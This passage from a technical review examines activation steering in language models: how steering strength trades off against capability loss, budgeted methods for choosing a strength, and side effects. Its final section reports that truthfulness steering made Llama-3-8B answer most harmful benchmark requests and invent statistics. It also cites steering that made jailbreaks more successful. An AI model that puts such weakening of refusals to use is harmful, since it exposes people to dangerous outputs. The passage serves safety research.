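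Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As strength increased, preference rose in a straight line, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell in both directions and eventually levelled off. The curves had similar shapes when they changed the model's weights instead and scaled that change, so the pattern isn't specific to steering vectors.

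The formulas for these curves fit the data closely. However, they are based on the assumption that later layers process activations less reliably the further those activations are from the manifold, so the close fit is only indirect evidence that leaving the manifold causes the damage.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this more directly, using questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. It compares moving activations in a straight line with moving them along a manifold fitted to the model's activations. If the activations for the seven days formed a ring, for example, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut across the middle, where no day's activations lie. Steering along the manifold changed the output smoothly from one day to the next, while straight-line steering produced outputs far from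 the model's normal pattern of behaviour. Days of the week have an unusually simple order, though, and nobody knows what the equivalent manifold for truthfulness or refusal would look like.

### Relative strength

Raj calculates the relative strength of a push from the typical length of the activations at that layer:

η = |α| m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector before α multiplies it, and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. In the example above, a push of length 20 on an activation of length 100 has a relative strength of 0.2.

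The model rescales the activation before each later layer uses it, and relative strength also indicates how much of the original activation survives. If the push is at right angles to the activation, rescaling the sum to the original length shrinks the original part to 1/√(1 + η²) of its former size, where η is the relative strength. The original part keeps 98% of its size at a relative strength of 0.2, 71% at 1, and 24% at 4.

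Raw strengths can't be compared across layers because activations change in length as they pass through the network. Suppose the steering vector has length 10 at two layers, but activations typically have length 50 at the first and 200 at the second. With α = 2, the relative strength is 0.4 at the first layer and 0.1 at the second. Reaching a relative strength of 0.4 at the second layer would require α = 8.

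Activation lengths differ between models too, which may be the main reason Joad and colleagues needed a much higher strength on Gemma than on Llama-3-8B. Researchers also scale their vectors differently. Raj scales the vectors for all seven behaviours in the study to their average length at the layer, so the same α adds a vector of the same length for each behaviour.

Relative strength removes these differences of scale, but it doesn't account for the direction of the steering vector or the number of layers and tokens steered. For example, a relative strength of 0.2 at one layer isn't equivalent to 0.2 at every layer.

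### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive how a model's output changes with α. To make the mathematics tractable, they replace the transformer with a much simpler model and assume the following:

- Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. In their example, the concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters.
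- Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other.
- The model assigns one vector to each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. There are no layers in between.
- Training has worked perfectly, so the model's probabilities match those in the data.

The steering vector is the difference in means between q contexts that show the concept and q that don't. Each token z then has a number M(z), its average log-probability after the first group of contexts minus its average after the second:

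M(z) = (1/q) [Σ₊ log p(z | c) − Σ₋ log p(z | c)]

Tokens that belong to the target concept have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or below. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales so that the total is 1:

p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′ | c) exp(αM(z′))

The two-token example above is a special case in which M is 1 for the concept token and 0 for the correct one.

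By their first theorem, a token becomes more likely as α rises only while its M is above the average M of the model's current output. Steering keeps raising that average, so most tokens gain probability up to some strength and then lose it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. Suppose a model is steered toward joy, and the word that fits the sentence has M = 0, "happy" has M = 1 and "ecstatic" has M = 2. As α rises, "happy" gains probability until the average M reaches 1 and then loses it, while "ecstatic" keeps gaining.

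| Strength α | Fitting word | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

At a steering strength of α = 2, the output is more joyful but still varied. At α = 4, the model writes "ecstatic" most of the time, whether or not it fits. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so no single α is ideal for every prompt.

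The second theorem adds up all the tokens of a concept C. The average change in their probability is

Δp(C | α) = (1 / 2|C|) [tanh((ν(α) + r)/2) − tanh(r/2)]

Here |C| is the number of tokens in the concept, r is the log-odds of the concept without steering, and ν(α) is a function that starts at zero and grows at most linearly with α. In the two-token example, r is −2 and ν(α) is α. The target concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattening as it approaches 1. A concept that contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M eventually disappears from the output, whichever way one steers.

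The third theorem describes the damage. For small α, the increase in cross-entropy is

ΔCE(α) = (α²/2) Σ π_c Var_c(M) + o(α²)

where π_c is how often context c occurs, Var_c(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that can follow it, and o(α²) is a remainder that becomes negligible as α shrinks. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. In the two-token example, the variance is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, so the formula gives an increase of 0.052 at α = 1 and 0.013 at α = 0.5.

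Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always makes a model worse overall, but they assume a perfectly trained model. Any change to a model that already predicts as well as possible must make it worse. Real models don't predict that well, and a few earlier results show steering improving them. For example, perplexity and MMLU scores both improved slightly when LinEAS steered about 1% of Qwen-7B's units.

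Their last result is about actual transformers. As α grows without limit, the logits approach

LN(±v) Wᵀ

where LN is the final rescaling step, W is the matrix that converts activations into logits, and the sign depends on the direction of steering. The prompt doesn't appear in this expression. Every layer rescales its input, so its contribution stays bounded however large α gets, while αv keeps growing until it swamps everything else. The model then gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt, and cross-entropy stops rising because there is nothing left to lose. On a multiple-choice test, such a model would choose the same letter every time. Phi-3 Mini's strong preference for option C under heavy steering may be an early stage of this.

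### How well the theory matches real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, rudeness and mathematics. For each strength, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and asked a language model whether the concept was present. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

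The theory's predictions about damage matched the results best. In all the models, cross-entropy rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths, as the theory predicts. MMLU accuracy also fell as steering toward evil got stronger.

The probabilities of single tokens also changed much as predicted when steering acted on middle and late layers. Most rose and then fell as steering grew stronger, while a few tokens came to dominate. For joy, the most likely tokens at high strength included "happiness" and "ecstatic". At early layers, the dominant tokens often had nothing to do with the concept. The theory was also worse at predicting which tokens would dominate. They were generally the ones with the highest M only when steering acted on the last layer, but most steering is applied to middle layers.

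The S-shaped curve was the least reliable prediction, though according to the paper's appendix it held more often than not. The S-shape was clearer for joy than for lying, and less consistent in Llama 2 than in the other models. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In one such case, the judge had counted sad or gloomy words such as "cold" as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of the early rise.

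None of the 12 concepts is truthfulness, toxicity or refusal. The assumption that a concept is a set of tokens is reasonable for toxicity, at least for open insults, and for refusal, since refusals tend to start with a few stock phrases. It doesn't work for truthfulness, because "Paris" is a true answer to one question and a false answer to another, so the theory's S-shaped curve may not describe how truthfulness responds to steering. The prediction about very large steering strengths applies to all three, because it doesn't depend on what the vector represents.

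### Finding a less damaging push

If some directions are more costly to disturb than others, it should be possible to get the same effect with less damage by avoiding them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into an optimisation problem. If steering changes an activation from h to x, they define the damage as

J = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

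where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. This matrix gives more weight to directions along which activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model relies on them more. Suppose there are only two directions, with weights of 9 and 1. A push of length 2 costs 9 × 2² = 36 along the first and 1 × 2² = 4 along the second. The two pushes have the same relative strength, but one does nine times as much damage by this measure.

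Their method, COAST, searches for the x with the smallest J. The activation must keep its original length and reach a chosen cosine with the steering direction d. One can picture the possible activations as points on a globe with d at the north pole. A cosine of 0.5 then puts x on the 30th parallel north. An older method, Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), takes the shortest route from h to that parallel, along the meridian. COAST starts from the point Slerp reaches and moves along the parallel to where J is lower. In the experiments it took only one such step per activation, which kept the slowdown to between 1% and 4%.

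Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the effect of steering by the change in refusal behaviour, and the damage by accuracy on 100-question versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. When both methods had the same effect on refusal, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition.

But most of that gain doesn't seem to come from avoiding directions that damage the model, because Slerp did nearly as well. These results are averages over all the steering strengths tested.

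| Model | Effect, Slerp (%) | Effect, COAST (%) | Accuracy, Slerp (%) | Accuracy, COAST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than the other method on GSM8K for all four models, so it may help a little with multi-step reasoning. Otherwise the two methods were practically tied.

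Unlike plain addition, both methods keep the activation's length fixed, and this may prevent most of the damage. But both also benefit from how Nguyen and colleagues set the target cosine. For each token, they multiplied the size of the activation's existing cosine with d by a number between −1 and 1. Steering could therefore weaken or reverse a token's alignment with d but never make it stronger than it was, and it hardly changed tokens unrelated to d, whereas plain addition pushed every token equally. The experiment can't separate the benefit of fixed length from the benefit of these gentler targets, and it doesn't test amplifying a concept beyond its normal level.

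For Qwen2.5-14B, the paper also reports a correlation stronger than −0.9 between J and accuracy on each of the six benchmarks. Each data point is one steering method at one strength. Because J rises and accuracy falls as strength increases, the length of the change to the activations might alone correlate with accuracy almost as well.

### Does the damage depend on the concept?

Some evidence supports the idea that damage depends only on how strong the steering is. If that were true, the capability loss measured for truthfulness steering would predict the loss for toxicity or refusal steering at the same relative strength. Very strong steering removes the prompt's influence on the output whatever the vector represents, and cross-entropy rose in the same way for all 12 concepts that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested. In Phi-3 Mini, amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could do even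 more damage than amplifying refusal.

At moderate strengths, however, the damage depends on a vector's direction as well as its size. In the cross-entropy formula, it depends on the variance of M, which can differ greatly between vectors. Suppose one vector adds 1 logit per unit of strength to a group of words with a total probability of 0.001, and another does the same for a group with a total probability of 0.5. The variances are about 0.001 and 0.25, so at small strengths the second vector does about 250 times as much damage. The first vector also becomes harmful as strength increases, and by α = 7 its rare words make up about half of the output.

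Raj compared CAA vectors with three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that changed the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. The CAA vectors changed the target behaviour much more than any of the controls. So the intended effect isn't just a by-product of disturbing the model, and two vectors that change the output on unrelated text equally can differ greatly in usefulness.

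The damage depends on where and how steering is applied, not just on the concept. In the *CausalDetox* experiments on Llama-3-8B, steering against toxicity at the attention heads chosen by ITI raised perplexity sharply on one dataset, while steering at a different set of heads did not.

The damage is therefore better explained by the steering itself, including its strength, direction and location, than by the concept it targets. The concept still matters indirectly, because it limits which directions work and how strongly one has to steer along them. For example, a refusal vector might do no more damage than a toxicity vector when both have a relative strength of 0.2. But if refusal needs a strength of 0.4 to have a useful effect, the small-strength formula predicts four times as much damage at that strength.

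## Choosing a strength under a limit on capability loss

Some vectors reduce capability more than others, so a strength that was safe for truthfulness may be too high for toxicity or refusal. Raj proposes deciding in advance how much capability loss is acceptable, finding the setting with the largest behavioural effect within that limit, and then testing it once on data that wasn't used to choose it. Raj tried this with contrastive activation addition (CAA) on four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and hallucination but not toxicity.

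### From data to a fixed setting

Raj first splits each behaviour's matched pairs into three groups, one for building the vector, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. For refusal, these groups have 275, 92 and 91 pairs. Raj also splits the questions that measure capability, using about half to choose the strength and the rest for the final test. These questions come from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday event.

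Raj chooses the layer based on behaviour alone. Raj first steers at every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and finds the layer where the two results differ most, then tries nine strengths, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, at each of the nine layers around it. The gain is the change in the average probability of the option that matches the behaviour, counted as positive when it goes the intended way. For each layer, Raj adds the best gain when steering toward the behaviour to the best gain when steering away, and picks the layer with the largest sum.

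Only then do the capability questions come in. For each strength α and benchmark k, Raj computes the change in accuracy and a lower confidence bound L_k(α), which is a pessimistic estimate of that change. The bound comes from a bootstrap: a computer redraws the set of questions at random 10,000 times, with repeats, and records how much the change in accuracy varies. The chosen strength is

α* = argmax G(α), subject to min_k L_k(α) ≥ −ε

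where G(α) is the behavioural gain and ε is the budget, the largest acceptable loss. The minimum means that every benchmark has to stay within the budget. The candidates are zero and the strengths with the intended sign, so the rule can always fall back on leaving the model alone.

Suppose we want to increase some invented behaviour. At layer 12, the best gains are 0.16 toward the behaviour and 0.09 away from it. At layer 13, they are 0.14 and 0.15. The rule selects layer 13 because its two gains add up to 0.29, compared with 0.25 at layer 12, even though layer 12 gives a larger gain in the direction we want. The next table gives the gain at layer 13 and the lower bound for each benchmark, in percentage points.

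| Strength | Gain | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.09 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −5.9 | −4.8 | −7.0 |

With a budget of 1 point, we choose a strength of zero, because even 0.5 loses more than 1 point on ARC-Challenge. A strength of 0.25 might have stayed within the budget, but it isn't on the grid. A 3-point budget allows a strength of 1, and a 5-point budget allows 1.5. If we had protected only MMLU, we could have used 1.5 with a 3-point budget, but we would have lost more than 3 points on HellaSwag.

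We now fix the strength at 1 and run the final test. The setting passes if the lower bound on its behavioural gain is above zero and the capability bounds on all three benchmarks are within the limit. Suppose the gain on the test pairs is 0.08, with a lower bound of 0.03, but the capability bounds on the new questions are −1.6, −3.2 and −1.9. The setting fails because the ARC-Challenge bound, −3.2, is outside the limit. We can't go back and try 0.5, because we would then be using the test questions to choose the setting and could no longer use them to check it.

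### How many settings survived

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering make 56 combinations for each budget.

| Budget (points) | Strength zero chosen | Nonzero settings | Behavioural effect confirmed | Capability limit met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 56 | – | – | 43 |

With capability loss limited to 1 point, the rule usually chose not to steer, and 15 of the 24 settings it did choose then failed. At 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Raising the limit to 5 points added only three more passing settings, probably because a looser limit also lets the rule pick stronger settings, which use up the extra loss allowed.

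The behavioural effects carried over to the test data much better than the capability limits did. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings (the same one can be chosen under several limits), the average gain was 0.125 on the data used for choosing and 0.124 on the test data. How often settings stayed within the limit on the test data also varied by model. With a 1-point limit, four of Mistral 7B's five nonzero settings did so, and none of Llama 2 7B's three did. With a 3-point limit, Mistral had the lowest share, at 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 7B the highest, at 12 of 14.

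Raj's results suggest that the best layer for one behaviour may also work for another. Hallucination, which here means making up facts or accepting a false premise, is the behaviour closest to truthfulness. In all four models, the same layer was best for both hallucination and refusal. It was layer 13 in the two Llama models and Mistral, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5. The best layer varied more for other behaviours. For sycophancy, it was layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 16 in Llama 3.1, although the two models have the same number of layers. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers instead of 32, yet its best layers came later, so a layer number from one model family is a poor guide to another.

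Raj ran the controls described earlier at each of the 109 settings, using 20 random vectors of the same length as the CAA vector, 20 vectors computed from shuffled labels, and 20 vectors whose effect on predictions for unrelated prompts was within 10% of the CAA vector's. In every model, the average gain from each control was between −0.011 and 0.014, compared with 0.124 for CAA overall.

CAA beat nearly the whole range of results from control vectors of the same length in 105 of the 109 settings. It did so in 92 settings against control vectors that caused the same disturbance, but in only 79 against vectors made from shuffled labels. The shuffled-label vectors were probably harder to beat because shuffling, which swaps the two answers in about half of the pairs, rarely cancels the concept exactly. Scaling the leftover vector back to full length then magnifies whatever remains of the real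 direction, with either the right or the wrong sign. The average effect stays near zero, but single vectors can have quite large effects.

### Damage or too few questions?

Steering can fail a 1-point budget without having harmed the model. Raj says low survival at this budget may partly come from conservative confidence bounds on a limited number of questions, and rough arithmetic supports this.

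Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of questions, half for better and half for worse, so accuracy is unaffected. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the measured change is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points. The lower bound is about two standard errors below the measured change, so it averages −1.0, right at the limit. A harmless vector would therefore fail on MMLU about half the time, and would pass all three benchmarks only about one time in eight if their errors are independent. If steering changed the correctness of just 1% of answers, the bound would average −0.5 and the vector would nearly always pass.

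A harmless vector that changes 4% of answers would need around 6,000 questions per benchmark to pass a 1-point limit reliably. With a 3-point limit, 1,500 questions are plenty for that vector. A stronger vector that changes 10% of answers with no net loss would still fail on at least one benchmark about one time in six. In Raj's results, 11 of 55 settings (one in five) exceeded the 3-point limit, so some of those failures could be noise.

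The measured change and the bound together help show whether testing more questions would be useful. If accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the bound is −1.2, more questions may settle whether the strength is acceptable. If accuracy fell by 4 points, the strength is too high for a 3-point limit, and more questions are unlikely to change that.

### What the protected benchmarks missed

A budget limits losses only on the benchmarks it covers. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two benchmarks that were not used to choose them. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, the mathematics word problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget.

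The GSM8K result is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions. If steering changes the outcome on a fifth of them, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a typical fall of 10 points in one condition could be due to chance. Only 14 of the 56 conditions had a confidence interval entirely below zero. The average over all 56 is better evidence, but the conditions aren't independent tests because they all used the same questions.

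Both losses tended to grow with relative strength. The rank correlation with relative strength was 0.82 for the loss in predicting text and 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K. A correlation of 1 would mean that the loss always rises with relative strength.

All three protected benchmarks are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution, in which small errors can build up. Protecting three similar benchmarks may therefore be less useful than protecting two different ones. Protecting three is still better than protecting one, because the tightest limit often came from MMLU for Llama 3.1 and from HellaSwag for the other three models.

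The text used to measure perplexity matters in the same way. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that steering every layer against toxicity raised perplexity on 1,000 human-written continuations by 24–26% for a Gemma model and by 12% for a Granite model. Earlier papers on Gemma2-2B, including the one by Rodríguez and colleagues, found increases of only 1.5–7.2% on Wikipedia sentences. The vectors may raise perplexity less on Wikipedia text because the toxicity examples come from Wikipedia talk pages, but nobody has tested this. A setting that keeps the increase under 5% on encyclopedia text could far exceed that limit on the kind of text that users write.

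### A budget for toxicity

For toxicity, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) come closest to Raj's approach in *GAPS*. They tried a range of strengths on two small models and kept the strength with the least toxic output among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowered the average probability of the correct MMLU answer by at most 3%. The 3% is relative, so for Gemma-3 4B, which starts at 0.586, the limit is a drop of about 1.8 points, tighter than Raj's 3.

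They used this budget to compare methods that don't push every token equally, including the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues (CAST) and DSAS, which scales the push by the output of a probe. GAPS also selects which units (individual numbers in the activation) to change. It changes a unit only if the unit separates toxic from non-toxic text well and its current value is more likely for toxic text. For example, if a unit averages 4 on toxic text and 0 on non-toxic text, with equal spread, GAPS changes it only when its value is above 2.

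| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma-3 4B (%) | Toxic continuations, Qwen-3 1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Steering only the units that need it allows stronger steering for the same loss of capability. Most of the gain came from checking each unit's current value. On Qwen, using only that check with DSAS (1.86%) worked better than the full method.

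MMLU limited the steering strength on Gemma, and perplexity limited it on Qwen. Gemma's best setting had an MMLU score of 0.569, just above the floor of 0.568, while perplexity was still below its ceiling, so a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed somewhat stronger steering. On Qwen, perplexity was almost at its ceiling and MMLU had hardly changed, so a limit on MMLU alone would have allowed much stronger steering.

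These figures come from a less cautious method than Raj's. Fereidouni and colleagues compare the measured changes with the budget, without using a lower confidence bound, and report the best result in the sweep. Based on Raj's survival rates, we should expect some settings chosen this way to exceed the budget on new questions.

Steering against toxicity also needs a limit on how far the quality of the generated text can fall, because broken text rarely counts as toxic. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used a language model to judge both toxicity and fluency, and found that CAA reduced toxicity most only at strengths where fluency dropped sharply, so choosing a strength by toxicity score alone would lead to those strengths.

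### Limits in other studies, including larger models

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) chose the layer and strength for two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They picked the settings that made replies most honest, or most compassionate, while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. A judge rated coherence based on fluency, structure and grammar. The methods and the scores on the MASK honesty benchmark match those in *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

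They then tested capability on MMLU and two sets of open-ended requests. Adding a constant vector made Llama worse on all three, even at the strength that had met the coherence limit. The fixed-point method also reduced Llama's capability somewhat but did little harm to Qwen. A model can evidently keep writing fluent, well-organised prose while getting worse at answering questions, so a fluency limit can't replace testing what the model knows.

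*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares settings on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B by the rate of harmful replies to jailbreak prompts and by average performance on four capability tests, including GSM8K. It looks for the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures. Its method keeps activations from going beyond a threshold along a direction instead of adding a vector, so the thresholds can't be reused as steering strengths. An average is also less strict than Raj's minimum, because a 12-point drop on one test lowers the average by only 3 points if the other three don't change.

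Choosing the strength before looking at capability can make a method look worse than it is. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) picked the strength with the best behavioural score for each method, then checked whether the loss on four general benchmarks was acceptable. For refusal, CAA passed this check on all four models and inference-time intervention (ITI) failed it on all four, but ITI might have passed at a lower strength. Neither method met FaithSteer-BENCH's separate standard for control over refusal, so CAA did not succeed overall.

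A further option is to combine everything into one score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, rate each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the request (I) and how fluent it is (F), then choose the strength with the highest average of

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply that scores zero on any of the three ratings gets zero overall, so the formula punishes gibberish. But it treats the ratings as interchangeable, and ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 in any order. It also leaves out knowledge and arithmetic. These were measured separately, and across 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Unlike the formula, a limit on capability loss makes the acceptable loss explicit.

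### A checklist for moving from truthfulness to toxicity

If someone has a working truthfulness vector and wants to reduce toxicity in the same model, the evidence suggests working in the following order.

1. Build a new vector from toxic and non-toxic text, and measure behaviour on text that the model generates. Raj's two-option score has no natural equivalent here, and in Raj's own tests gains on multiple-choice questions didn't always carry over to free-form text. Use enough prompts. If 4% of continuations are toxic, 1,000 prompts produce about 40 toxic texts, and a fall to 20 is probably real. With 200 prompts, a fall from 8 to 4 could easily be luck.
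2. Start the search for a layer near the old one, but do search. Raj's match between hallucination and refusal makes the old layer a reasonable first guess, although toxicity wasn't part of that study. Judge layers only by how well they reduce toxicity, since nobody needs a layer that is also good at increasing it. With ITI, try the attention outputs again as well, because Rodríguez and colleagues found that the best site for truthfulness did nothing against toxicity.
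3. Find the strength at which the output breaks down, and search only below it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend this as a first step, before looking for the largest effect within a quality budget. It saves running expensive benchmarks on hopeless settings. Include some very weak strengths, so that a strict budget doesn't force a choice between too much and nothing.
4. Protect different kinds of capability: general knowledge, a task with several written steps, fluency, and perplexity on the kind of text the model will actually see. Add truthfulness to the list, since a model that becomes politer and less accurate may be a bad trade. Refusal of harmful requests belongs there too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed MMLU and TriviaQA accuracy by less than 5%, yet it made jailbreak attacks more successful.
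5. Set a separate budget for each test, according to how precisely it can measure a loss. With 1,000 mathematics problems, a harmless vector that changes a fifth of the outcomes would often fail a budget of less than about 5.5 points. Every added test is also another chance to fail by accident. Five independent tests that a harmless vector passes 90% of the time would together reject it about 40% of the time.
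6. Fix the setting, test it once on new data, and report the result even if it fails.

The strength has to be chosen again when the model changes as well as the concept. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B stayed usable at sycophancy steering strengths from −2.5 to 2.5 but produced a lot of degenerate output at −6, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed usable over the whole range tested.

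For refusal, the same checklist needs a limit on over-refusal, which the three benchmarks in Raj's budget can't detect.

### When the right strength is zero

Zero is the right strength when no other strength stays within the budget, provided that the test had enough questions to show that a harmless vector is harmless. Zero is also right when the behavioural gain disappears on new data. For 7 of Raj's 55 nonzero settings at the 3-point budget, the lower bound on the gain was no longer above zero on new data.

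Prompting is simpler than steering and may also work better. Yang and colleagues found no activation steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without larger side effects. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prompt written by a language model raised the concept score by 0.96 out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Adding a difference-in-means vector at a fixed layer raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each, though that layer may not have been the best one for every concept.

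However, their test was about making a model express a concept. Prompting seems less dependable for removing toxicity, since it backfired on most of the models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested. It is therefore worth testing a prompt under the same limit on capability loss as the vector, and with the same final test. If the prompt reduces toxicity as much with less capability loss, the steering strength should be zero.

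## What steering toward one concept does to the others

Subtracting Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector, described earlier, made a model slightly more truthful. This is plausible because a model that agrees with its users will repeat some of their mistakes.

Other side effects are unwanted. For example, a model steered toward truthfulness might keep its MMLU score and fluency but start answering requests it used to refuse.

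### Truthfulness and harmful requests

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that normally refuses nearly all harmful requests. It first tried two existing methods, ITI and TruthX (which learns its truthfulness direction with an autoencoder). Both methods made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA, but they also made it answer more of the harmful requests in the AdvBench and StrongReject benchmarks.

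They then made a new direction by fine-tuning the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. They allowed only a rank-1 change to the weights that produce an MLP's output, which can move the output along only one direction. Whatever the model learned about giving wrong answers therefore had to go into that direction. Steering along this direction makes the model less accurate, and steering the opposite way makes the model more accurate.

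In the table, a positive strength means steering toward truthfulness. A harmful request counts as answered if Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety classifier from Meta, rated the reply unsafe.

| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | AdvBench requests answered (%) | StrongReject requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
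| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Up to a strength of 2, the side effect is small. The model answers about 11 of the roughly 500 AdvBench requests, up from about 4. But TruthfulQA accuracy rises by only 1.2 points at strength 2, which could easily be noise. Between 2 and 3, accuracy rises by less than 5 points, while the share of harmful requests answered rises by 26 points on AdvBench and 38 on StrongReject. So no strength in this table makes the model clearly more truthful while keeping its refusals reliable.

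As with multiple-choice answers, we would expect a sudden jump if the opening words of a refusal are normally much more likely than those of a compliant reply. A safety test at a low steering strength is therefore a poor guide to the model's behavior at a higher one.

It is less clear how much of this effect is specific to truthfulness. The experiment has no control with random vectors of the same length, like the ones Raj used, and some of the steered replies begin with garbled contractions such as "I'm't", which suggests the steering also did more general damage. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. They must come from a different test than MC1, because the same unsteered model scores 34.8% on MC1 in another of the paper's experiments.

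Steering toward truthfulness can also make a model more willing to answer without making it more accurate. In one example, the unsteered model refuses a loaded question about race and crime, while the model steered toward truthfulness answers with six crime rates. All six end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model very probably made them up.

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran ITI on three Llama 2 chat models. With ITI, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 26% of the AdvBench requests, the 13-billion model 9% and the 70-billion model 21%. The researchers conclude that the trade-off also exists in larger models. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't include rates for the unsteered models, so we can't tell how many of these answers were due to ITI.

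### Do the two behaviours share attention heads?

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues propose that some attention heads contribute to both false answers and refusals. They tested each head by switching it off and measuring how much log-probability the wrong and right answers lost:

C = (loss for the wrong answer) − (loss for the right answer)

Suppose that switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's score by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1. Then C, the difference between the two drops, is 0.4, and the head supports the wrong answer. When the test was repeated with refusals and harmful replies in place of wrong and right answers, many of the same heads supported refusals. Steering toward truthfulness made the heads behind false answers less active. If the same heads help produce refusals, this steering would weaken refusal too.

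When the team disabled 20 of the shared heads, the model answered many more harmful requests. This shows that those heads matter for refusal, which is unsurprising because they were chosen partly for supporting refusals. A better test would compare the shared heads with refusal heads that play no part in false answers. The way the team found the refusal heads was also somewhat circular. They used 157 StrongReject prompts on which steering had already overcome the model's refusal, which made them more likely to find heads affected by steering.

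A simpler explanation is that many changes to a model weaken refusal. The paper's fine-tuning experiments give this some support. Training a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) on harmless commonsense questions raised the share of AdvBench requests the model answered from 0.8% to 2.9%, even though its score on MC1, a measure of truthfulness, fell from 34.8% to 33.2%. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* similarly reports that vectors made for other purposes can have side effects on safety.

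The trade-off may be avoidable, at least in fine-tuning. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to refusals but not to false answers. They then removed the part of each training update that lay along those features. For example, if an update were (3, 4) and the refusal feature lay along the first axis, they would apply (0, 4) instead.

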